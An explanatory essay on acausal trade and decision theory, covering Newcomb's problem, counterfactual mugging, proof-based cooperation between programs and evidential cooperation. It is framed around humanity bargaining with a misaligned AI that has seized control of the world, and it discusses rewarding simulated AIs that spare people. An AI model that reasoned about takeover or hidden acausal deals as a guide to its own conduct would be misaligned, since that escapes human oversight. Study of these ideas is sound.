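# Acausal trade between humanity and a misaligned AI, and why the party that initiates it must be updateless

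## How agents who cannot observe each other might trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who can neither observe nor affect each other. Each benefits the other because it predicts what the other will do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. It has drawn attention in AI safety because a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might be able to take control of the world. Several writers have proposed that humanity could trade with such an AI for its survival. In branches of history (real quantum branches or mere possibilities) where people keep control of AI, they would reward an AI for the mercy it shows in branches where they lose control. Whether such a bargain can hold depends on how the parties make decisions, and much of the difficulty already appears in cases without AI.

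Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, live so far apart that no signal can pass between them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives Alice 10 units of some resource and Bob 5. Each can spend units on either person's goal, and each cares about what happens in both places. Alice's goal yields one point per unit, wherever anyone spends it. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, where producing x points for him takes x²/2 units. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 points and Bob gets √10, about 3.16.

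They could both do better. Suppose Alice spends 2 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3 on hers. Alice then has 8 + 3 = 11 points. Bob has 2 points from Alice's 2 units and another 2 from the 2 units he kept, which makes 4. The possible outcomes, with Alice's points first, are these:

| | Bob spends 3 units on Alice's goal | Bob keeps his units |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice spends 2 units on Bob's goal** | 11, 4 | 8, 5.16 |
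| **Alice keeps her units** | 13, 2 | 10, 3.16 |

Alice is 2 points better off keeping her units, and Bob is about 1.16 points better off keeping his, whatever the other does. Neither can inspect the other's work or complain about it later.

Alice can trade with Bob only if she thinks it likely enough that someone like him exists, and knows roughly what he wants and what he can do for her. Stuart Armstrong's introduction to the subject, *Acausal trade*, includes the uncertainty about existence in its model. The agents are in separate rooms and never meet, and each room is occupied only with some probability.

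Alice must also believe that whether Bob helps her depends on whether she helps him. Let q be the probability that Bob helps if Alice helps, and r the probability that he helps if she does not. Helping gives her 8 + 3q points on average and keeping gives her 10 + 3r, so helping is better only if q − r is more than two thirds. By the same calculation, Bob needs a gap of more than about 0.58. If Bob would help in any case, q and r are equal and Alice has no reason to help him. Doubt about whether Bob exists also shrinks the gap. If Alice thinks the probability that he exists is at most one half, this particular bargain fails even if he would predict her perfectly.

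Because nothing passes between Alice and Bob, his behaviour can depend on hers only if the two are alike in some way or he predicts what she will do. *Acausal trade*, an article on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that agents might predict each other by simulation, or by analysing each other's behaviour without simulating it. It adds that each might only need to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal. Full simulation is probably wasteful, and *Acausal normalcy* points out that arguments or formal proofs about the other party would take much less computation.

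Treutlein reserves the term "acausal trade" for agreements that agents reach by simulating each other, and treats cooperation based on similarity as a special case. He thinks people might manage to cooperate through similarity, but that trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI. He also doubts that there is a principled line between the two. Alice cannot work out what Bob would do before she decides, because his choice depends on his prediction of her decision. Bob has the same problem with her, and there is no agreed solution to this circularity.

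### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem contains only one half of this arrangement, an agent whose reward depends on a prediction of its choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) analyses a version in which a predictor examines you and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. Nobody can change the contents afterwards. You then choose between taking the opaque box alone and taking both boxes.

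Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that would be the best news, given what you now know. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The expected winnings are then:

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, so the predictor needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time, only slightly better than a coin flip. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The threshold is low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times as large, the predictor would need to be right more than 55% of the time.

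An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what it now knows. Its choice has no effect on a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty, so it assigns the same probability p to the box being full whichever option it considers. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The CDT agent therefore takes both, whatever p is and however accurate the predictor is.

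Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the difference between EDT and CDT in statistical terms. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), its expected utility U given that its act A is in fact a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), its expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. For a crowd of people facing the boxes, the EDT formula compares those who take one box with those who take two, and with a good predictor most of the one-boxers are millionaires. The CDT formula compares what the whole crowd would get if everyone were forced to take one box with what it would get if everyone were forced to take both, after the predictor had finished. Being forced to take both always leaves people $1,000 richer.

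One-boxers argue that people who take one box leave rich. Two-boxers answer that an action is not always worth taking just because it would be good news. They often cite the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene both inclines people to smoke and raises their risk of cancer. Giving up smoking would be welcome evidence about your genes, but it would not change them. There is still no consensus after 57 years. Neal sides with CDT, and holds that taking both boxes is right against any predictor that someone could build today by sorting people into categories. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate your thoughts. You could not then tell whether you were the original or the simulation, and if you might be the simulation, your choice might cause the $1,000,000 to go into the box, so even a CDT agent would take one box. Not knowing which of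 several indistinguishable situations you are in is called self-locating uncertainty.

Leaving simulations aside, a CDT agent in Alice's place sets q equal to r because nothing she does affects Bob, so she keeps her units. An EDT agent helps if she considers her choice strong enough evidence about his.

### Choosing before or after updating

Choosing by evidence stops helping once an agent already has the evidence. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. Before deciding, she can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty, and she would learn nothing new about it by leaving the $1,000 behind.

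Making both boxes transparent has the same effect. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. The predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who sees the $1,000,000 and follows either CDT or EDT takes both boxes, because it already knows what they contain and taking both gets it an extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so such agents nearly always find the large box empty, and they win $11,000 on average. An agent who is sure to leave the $1,000 behind whenever the large box is full wins $990,010 on average. CDT and EDT agents can calculate this too, and they would commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000 if someone offered them a way to bind themselves.

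An updateless agent needs no such device. It follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation that might arise. An updateful agent instead chooses each act using everything it has learned so far. Standard CDT and EDT are both updateful.

Updateless agents can still respond to what they see. For example, the policy that wins $990,010 includes taking the $1,000 when the large box is empty. Martín Soto explains in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the agent's earlier beliefs determine which later information its actions may depend on. A disadvantage is that an agent that has ruled out responding to some fact won't respond to it even when doing so would have been useful.

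Whether an agent updates before choosing is a separate question from which kind of dependence between choice and outcome it counts. Besides causal and evidential dependence there is a logical kind. Two calculators running the same program must show the same answer, though neither causes the other to show it. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories, including functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, on which an agent treats its choice as fixing the output of every accurate copy or prediction of itself. MacDermott and colleagues sort the options along both lines:

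| | Causal dependence | Evidential dependence | Logical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** | CDT. Opaque box: takes both. Transparent: takes both. | EDT. Opaque box: takes one. Transparent: takes both. | Updateful functional decision theory. Opaque box: takes one. Transparent: takes both. |
| **Updateless** | Updateless CDT. Takes one in each case. | Updateless EDT. Takes one in each case. | Functional decision theory. Takes one in each case. |

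Discussions of functional decision theory tend to conflate whether an agent updates with which kind of dependence it counts, because the theory departs from CDT on both. With transparent boxes, the choice depends only on whether the agent updates. All the updateful agents take both boxes and all the updateless ones leave the $1,000, even the one that counts only causal effects. The kind of dependence matters in other problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma between copies, where updateless CDT still recommends defection. The history of timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, also shows that the two questions are separate. According to the opening notes of *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation among researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, it gave way to functional and updateless decision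 theory because it failed on problems such as counterfactual mugging, where the agent has to pay after learning the outcome.

The logical column also has a weakness, which is that nobody has a formal theory of logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues therefore concede that they cannot say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what its choice logically controls. They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. It also appears to differ from functional decision theory only on problems, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

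### Initiators and responders

Alice and Bob had matching roles, but in many proposed trades the roles differ. The initiator sets up the trade by adopting a policy of rewarding whoever acts in its favour. The responder is the party whose conduct the initiator hopes to change with that policy. If Alice resolves to spend 2 units on Bob's goal provided he spends 3 on hers, she is the initiator and Bob, who has to guess whether she means it, is the responder.

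Trades also differ in what the parties can find out afterwards. Armstrong's *“Fully” acausal trade* reserves that phrase for cases with no causal link in either direction, then or later. It contrasts playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next universe with playing against a copy in the next room. You will meet the copy in the next room after the game, which may give you ordinary causal reasons to cooperate.

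In other trades, one party can check what the other did before doing its own part. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Dávid Matolcsi proposes that humans who have kept control of AI should simulate AI takeovers and reward the simulated AIs that spare people. The humans would see how each AI behaved, but the AI would have to act on a guess about whether they would reward it. Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade.

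Suppose Alice can check in this way and, long after Bob's death, receives a record showing that he spent 3 units on her goal. She will have 13 points if she keeps all her units and 11 if she spends some on his goal, as she resolved to. If Bob had expected her to keep them all, he would have spent nothing on her goal, and she would have had 10.

The claim to be tested generalises from her position. An initiator does its part of the trade when doing so can no longer benefit it. An agent that decides afresh at that point will not do its part, and a good predictor will foresee this and do nothing for it. Only an agent that keeps to an earlier policy will do its part, so the party that initiates an acausal trade must be updateless, whichever kind of dependence it takes into account. The claim does not require the responder to be updateless, because the responder acts while it still has something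 to gain.

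## The prisoner's dilemma between copies

When two copies of the same agent trade, they choose from the same position, and neither has to pay after learning what the other did. The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent and her twin choose in separate rooms without communicating. They reason in the same way, and they know it. The payoffs, with the agent's first, are these:

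| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

Two copies can have different interests. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that two selfish copies can both want "everything to me" and still disagree about who should get the money.

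As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent uses the same probability for both options, here the probability c that her twin will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth c × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of c, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they each get $1,000.

An EDT agent uses a different probability that her twin cooperates for each of her own options. If she cooperates, her twin has almost certainly cooperated too, and she can expect $1,000,000. If she defects, she can expect $1,000. She therefore cooperates.

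An LDT agent also cooperates, but she decides by asking what her reasoning should conclude. Her copy in the other room is going through the same reasoning, so she considers only the two outcomes in which both make the same choice.

Leslie (1991) described the same relation between himself and a double in the other half of the universe. He could get a bird killed there by throwing a stone at one here, because his double would do the same. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as causation for getting things done.

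Lewis (1979) disagreed, arguing in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are one. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand behind. The other prisoner's choice therefore plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Lewis would take the thousand however sure he was that the two would decide alike, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers the game from a programmer's side and concludes that an algorithm that will play against a perfect copy of itself should not follow causal decision theory (CDT). One could accept both views, because Lewis was judging the choice of a prisoner already in the game, while a programmer decides in advance how both copies will play.

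### When the copy is imperfect

Let p be the probability that the other player acts as the agent does, whichever way she acts. To an EDT agent, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is worth more when p is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis writes this threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

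Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses a more ordinary dilemma, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and the player he exploits gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3 − 2p:

| Probability of acting alike | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
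| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Here the agent should stop cooperating once p falls to 0.75. The rule is easy to misapply to an opponent who cooperates with everyone. He is certain to match her if she cooperates and certain not to if she defects, so her choice is no evidence about his, and she does better to defect. Lewis allows for this by averaging the two probabilities of a match, which gives one half in this case.

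LDT's recommendation for partial copies is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the dependence between two calculations without removing it. At the opposite extreme from exact copies, in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), functional decision theory defects against a CDT agent, whose decision does not depend on the same function. Without a theory of logical dependence, LDT has no agreed answer for the cases in between, whereas EDT needs only p.

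The copies in these calculations don't need to be updateless, because each chooses without knowing the other's move. An updateful EDT agent still has her reason to cooperate when she acts, so she will cooperate. If her twin moved first and she saw that the twin had cooperated, she would take the extra $1,000, as she does in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Only a policy adopted earlier could then keep her cooperating. The party that initiates an acausal trade is in this second situation.

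### Cooperation between different programs

Two agents need not be copies if each can work out what the other will do. In one version of the dilemma, each player is a program that receives the other's source code before it moves. (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has language models write the programs.) The obvious strategy is to run the opponent's code and copy its move. If both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever.

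The simplest solution is a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an opponent whose code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate and nobody can exploit them, but even adding a comment to one of them makes both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about its own proofs. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that they would wait for each other forever. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

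People tend to assume that a sound system of arithmetic could prove, for any statement, "if this statement is provable, then it is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can prove this only for statements that it can already prove outright. So if it can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S. For two FairBots the argument goes as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
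2. If S has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So if S is provable, S is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, and arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can also prove S. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The argument depends on what the programs do, so they need not look alike. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different formal systems. As long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could gain a point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a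 program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

No computer could run the original FairBot, because it may search through proofs of any length. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and all of them either expected both searches to fail and the programs to defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. His bounded form of Löb's theorem shows that the programs cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers two quite different programs, if each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and if its limit on proof length grows fast enough with the length of the other's code. Nobody has worked out how large k must be in practice. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026)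 lists this as an open problem and reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked cooperation proofs of this kind by machine.

FairBot keeps to a policy in a way that the twins do not. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate too, and an agent that decided afresh at that point would defect to get 3 points. But if FairBot's code allowed that, the proof would not exist. Critch uses the same fact against CDT. A FairBot prints its answer after its opponent has finished reasoning about it, so changing the answer to "defect" would seem to gain a point without affecting the opponent. Yet no program can get the 3 points by defecting against a FairBot that cooperates. Proof-based trade therefore already relies on something like updatelessness, which the programmer supplies by fixing the rule in advance.

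Critch also draws on these results in *Acausal normalcy*, where he argues that simulation is the wrong mechanism for acausal trade. The trade is usually described as humanity simulating an alien civilisation that is simulating humanity, so that each simulation contains another. He proposes that each side could instead write out a self-supporting argument about the other, which avoids the infinite recursion. Besides Löb's theorem, he recommends Payor's lemma, which is simpler and has a six-line proof. It implies that two programs will cooperate if each is built to cooperate when it finds a proof that "if our cooperation is provable, it will happen".

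*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses programs that usually simulate their opponent but, with a small probability ε, act without simulating anything. With two players, this eventually ends the chain of simulations. With three, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the expected number of simulations keeps growing. Levine notes that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than proof and easier to follow.

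Critch's objection is convincing about the amount of computation required, since proofs would let civilisations avoid nested simulations. But a proof about a program has to start from its code, or at least from some reliable facts about it. Civilisations that have never been in contact do not have each other's code, so they would still have to find out whom they are dealing with.

### Agents with different goals in a large universe

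In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that people might cooperate with distant strangers solely because they reason alike. The idea, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, starts from the premise that a very large universe probably contains many civilisations whose members reason much as humans do but want different things. If humans give some weight to the goals of these civilisations, that is evidence that the civilisations give some weight to human goals. Treutlein extends his model of bargaining between Alice and Bob to explain when this cooperation would be worthwhile.

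Suppose there are a million other civilisations, some with Alice's goal and the rest with Bob's, and each can make the same sacrifice Alice or Bob made. Each civilisation of Alice's kind gives up 2 points of her goal, and each of Bob's kind adds 3. If everyone takes part and a share s of the civilisations have Alice's goal, the average change for her goal is 3(1 − s) − 2s points per civilisation, which is positive only if s is below 60%. Bob's goal gains 2 points from each civilisation of Alice's kind and loses about 1.16 at each of his own, so it benefits only if the share with his goal is below about 63%. If everyone agrees about the shares, the trade benefits both goals when between 37% and 60% of the civilisations have Alice's.

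Treutlein's general condition has the same form. An agent must expect to gain more from the other types than it loses when its own type compromises, with each type weighted by how common the agent thinks it is. If the agent is certain that everyone shares its goal, it has nobody to trade with. The condition also assumes that contributions from different places can be added together, which would be wrong for someone who cares about average wellbeing across the universe.

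The correlation can be much weaker than in a trade between two parties, where Alice's help had to raise the probability of Bob's by about 67 percentage points. Suppose the million civilisations are evenly split between the two goals, and Alice's choice to take part raises each one's probability of taking part by d. She gives up 2 points for certain and expects to gain 1,000,000 × d × 0.5, so taking part is worthwhile if d is more than four in a million. However, her choice has to be evidence about civilisations with the other goal as well as those that share hers. If it raises the probability for Bob's kind by less than two thirds as much as for her own, the expected losses outweigh the gains however many civilisations there are. Whether people with very different values reason alike about this question is an empirical matter that nobody can yet check.

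Doubt about the other side also reduces the gains from trade by more than one might expect. In one of Treutlein's examples, where each goal's value grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, the gains fall roughly with the square of the belief in the other type, so halving that belief cuts them to about a quarter. The gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

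Even willing parties would have to settle on the same bargain without talking. Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of equilibrium, in which players' choices can be correlated and each choice must be best given what it indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium, but so is any outcome that is better for everyone than pursuing their own goals separately. The concept therefore doesn't determine which bargain to choose. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from bargaining theory, might be a natural choice. He also shows that some groups could then do better by leaving the overall bargain and trading among themselves.

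Evidential cooperation does not require updatelessness, because everyone chooses without observing what the distant civilisations have done. Updating can still reduce the gains. If Alice takes having her goal as evidence that it is common, her estimate of s rises, and if it exceeds 60% she has no reason to trade.

### Taking money from causal decision theorists

Followers of CDT can say that they were never offered the million, because the twin was going to defect whatever they did, and that they made the best of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, therefore look for a case in which a CDT agent chooses to lose money when it could walk away.

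A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. Both know that her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer picks has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. An EDT agent buys neither box, because buying one loses $0.25 on average.

A CDT agent starts from its probabilities about what the seller did yesterday. At least one box must be full, and both are if she predicted no purchase. The two boxes' probabilities of being full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. The agent expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, for a profit of at least $0.50, and buys it. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

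The loss becomes certain if, on Monday, the seller offers to call off Tuesday's sale for $0.20 after making her prediction. On Monday, the CDT agent treats its purchase on Tuesday as an event to predict, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So it pays the $0.20, though it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

The seller can profit even from a buyer who is hard to predict. If her predictions are right 60% of the time, she makes a profit by replacing the $3 in the box with any sum between $2.00 and $2.50, and a CDT agent will still buy. The buyer could toss a coin, but the seller could then leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss.

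The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the argument targets a version of CDT that he knows of no one defending. In this version, which he calls "strawman CDT", agents act on the beliefs they held before deliberating, even if they know by the time they choose that another option is better. He thinks a choice should also be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you know you are making it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that no option in their game is ratifiable. An agent about to buy one box would rather have the other, and an agent about to buy neither would rather buy. Tossing an unpredictable coin would be ratifiable, but not if the seller leaves the boxes empty when she expects a toss. Schwarz's objection limits the argument to agents that act on their earlier beliefs, but it doesn't settle what a more reflective causal decision theorist should do when no option is ratifiable.

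An agent that chose a whole policy on Monday would save the $0.20, because a plan to refuse both offers is better than a plan to pay. This would not help with the original sale, which involves only one decision, so a causal agent would still buy. Another fix is for the agent to consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. Since each box might be the empty one, the agent buys neither. But it would still defect against its own copy, because it takes any option that is better whatever the other party has done.

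## Counterfactual mugging: paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent already knows the outcome of a coin toss when it decides whether to pay, whereas copies in a prisoner's dilemma choose before either knows what the other has done. A predictor called Omega, which never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again.

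Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 in expectation, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Paying is the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as its accuracy is the same for payers and refusers and is above 0.505.

A CDT agent refuses because handing over $100 has no effect on a coin that has already landed. An EDT agent also refuses. Before the toss, learning that it would pay would have been good news for the agent, because that would have meant receiving $10,000 on heads. After tails, its choice is evidence only about what Omega would have done on heads, and the agent knows that the coin didn't land heads. Omega foresees these refusals, so it gives such agents nothing when the coin lands heads. They average $0, while an agent that reliably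 pays averages $4,950.

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts on CDT and EDT, and adds that a CDT agent could pay in a repeated game to earn the reward in later rounds. Nesov's version rules this out because the offer is made only once. An updateless agent pays even when the offer is made only once. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the agent treats its decision as determining what happens in both the heads world and the tails world. It weights the two equally, even after hearing that the coin landed tails.

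One reader of Nesov's essay suggested a more ordinary parallel. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. He then asks you for the $100. One reply was that you would owe him the money. Another was that your lasting relationship with your neighbour gives you a reason to pay him that you don't have with Omega.

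### Other cases with the same structure

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker stranded in a desert, where she will die unless someone picks her up. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to the city if he expects her to pay him when they arrive, though he can't make her pay. Suppose the fare is $1,000, the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. A hitchhiker who is sure to pay gets 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average, while one who is sure not to pay gets 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. But once she reaches the city she is already safe, so a CDT or EDT agent keeps the $1,000. The driver usually predicts this and leaves such agents in the desert.

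Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. Its averages, $990,010 and $11,000, are each $1,000 more than the hitchhiker's because the small box always contains $1,000.

Like Alice after reading the record of Bob's help, the hitchhiker has already received what she wanted, and it is her turn to pay. Omega's victim has to pay for something he knows he will never get, which makes refusing seem more natural. Paying changes nothing the payer cares about in either case.

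*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure but no offer of money. A player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to her opponent. He then states a probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. His own penalties are set so that he does best by stating the probability he believes. He can't see her face, but he reasons well about how she thinks.

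If she draws a low card and shows it, her opponent sets p to 0 and she loses nothing, so a player who decides after looking will show it. But her opponent can infer that any card she hides is high. He then sets p to 1, and she loses $1 on every high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she always hides her card, his best guess for p is one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents, but the same policy saves her 75 cents when the card is high. Demski and Garrabrant consider the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The game requires only an opponent who understands her, so anyone with a secret to keep could face the same problem.

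| Case | Cost of paying | What the agent already knows | Average if it would pay | Average if it would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | The coin landed tails | $4,950 | $0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | She is safe in the city | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $1,000 | The large box is full | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Card game | 25 cents | The card is low | −25 cents | −50 cents |

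The same argument applies to all four cases:

1. The predictor acts in the agent's favour only if it predicts that the agent will pay in a certain situation.
2. In that situation, paying costs the agent something and causes nothing that it values.
3. Paying is not evidence of anything the agent values either, because the agent already knows how things turned out.
4. An updateful agent, whether causal or evidential, chooses the act that looks best given everything it knows.
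5. An updateful agent therefore does not pay (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. An accurate predictor foresees this and does not act in the agent's favour (from 1 and 5).

To get the benefit, an agent must be willing to pay even when paying looks worse than refusing, as an updateless agent is. Comparing policies instead of single acts is not enough, because an agent that counted only the outcomes still possible after tails would still find refusing better by $100. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, acting as you would have committed yourself to act means both choosing a rule and leaving your observations out of the calculation.

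Premise 3 assumes that the agent knows which situation it is in. If Omega predicts you by simulation, you face the same self-locating uncertainty as in Newcomb's problem. When the coin lands heads, the simulated you hears that it landed tails, and handing over the $100 causes the real you to receive $10,000. If you think the two possibilities are equally likely and care about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950. A CDT agent could accept this reasoning without ignoring anything it has learned.

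### Commitments and agents that rewrite themselves

Premise 2 fails if the agent has already bound itself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega. After tails, even a CDT agent would then pay the $100 to avoid the larger loss. If Omega makes its prediction after you sign, CDT and EDT agents would both want the contract, and would pay almost $4,950 for the chance to sign it. In Nesov's story they can't, because they first hear of the game after the toss.

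An initiator can therefore be updateful if something binds it before it learns the outcome. The commitment might also be psychological. In a discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one participant asks why a CDT agent in the hitchhiker's place couldn't perform a mental act that would make it pay later. A hitchhiker who can form an unbreakable resolution in the desert doesn't need to be updateless, but she no longer has a free choice in the city. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* relies on people making commitments before they know whether they will keep control of AI.

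An agent that could edit its own decision procedure would not need a separate contract for each trade. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe what a CDT agent would do with this ability. Suppose someone is about to copy the agent and have the copies play a prisoner's dilemma. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because this will cause both copies to cooperate. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it makes no change, because changing itself no longer changes the other copy. In general, it would adopt whatever policy has the best causal effects from the rewrite onwards. It would then do well in problems that begin after the rewrite, but still do badly in those that began earlier.

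In their retro blackmail problem, a researcher can release a virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay, which he predicts from a copy of its original code. The system knows all this and can rewrite itself before he decides, but too late to change the copy he uses.

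The agent would do best to rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. The researcher could work out from the original code that it would do this, and he would not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself cannot affect what he concludes from the original code. If he is going to predict that it pays, he will release the virus anyway, and refusing will lose it $150 million instead of $100 million. So it does not rewrite itself, and he releases the virus and collects the money. Depending on how the agent models his prediction, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

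An updateless CDT agent would also give in, because it too treats the prediction as independent of its policy. To refuse, an agent needs to be updateless and also take into account the evidential or logical dependence between its policy and the prediction.

This limitation is more serious in acausal trade. Armstrong points out in *Acausal trade* that a CDT agent's rewrite covers predictions that Omega makes after learning of the change. A partner who has never had contact with the agent will not learn of the rewrite, however early it happens, so a CDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself for such a partner. An EDT agent may have a reason if it acts before learning the outcome, because deciding to rewrite itself could be evidence about what the partner predicts.

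### Other branches that really exist

Nesov assumes that the coin gives the same result in nearly all quantum branches. Without this assumption, an updateful agent might have a reason to pay. If the coin is quantum and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, there is a real branch where the coin landed heads and Omega is deciding whether to give your counterpart $10,000. Paying in your branch is strong evidence that Omega gives your counterpart the money.

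An EDT agent that cares equally about both branches values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, even after seeing tails. If the branches have equal weight, it should still pay if it cares much less about the other branch, as long as it values a dollar there at more than one cent here.

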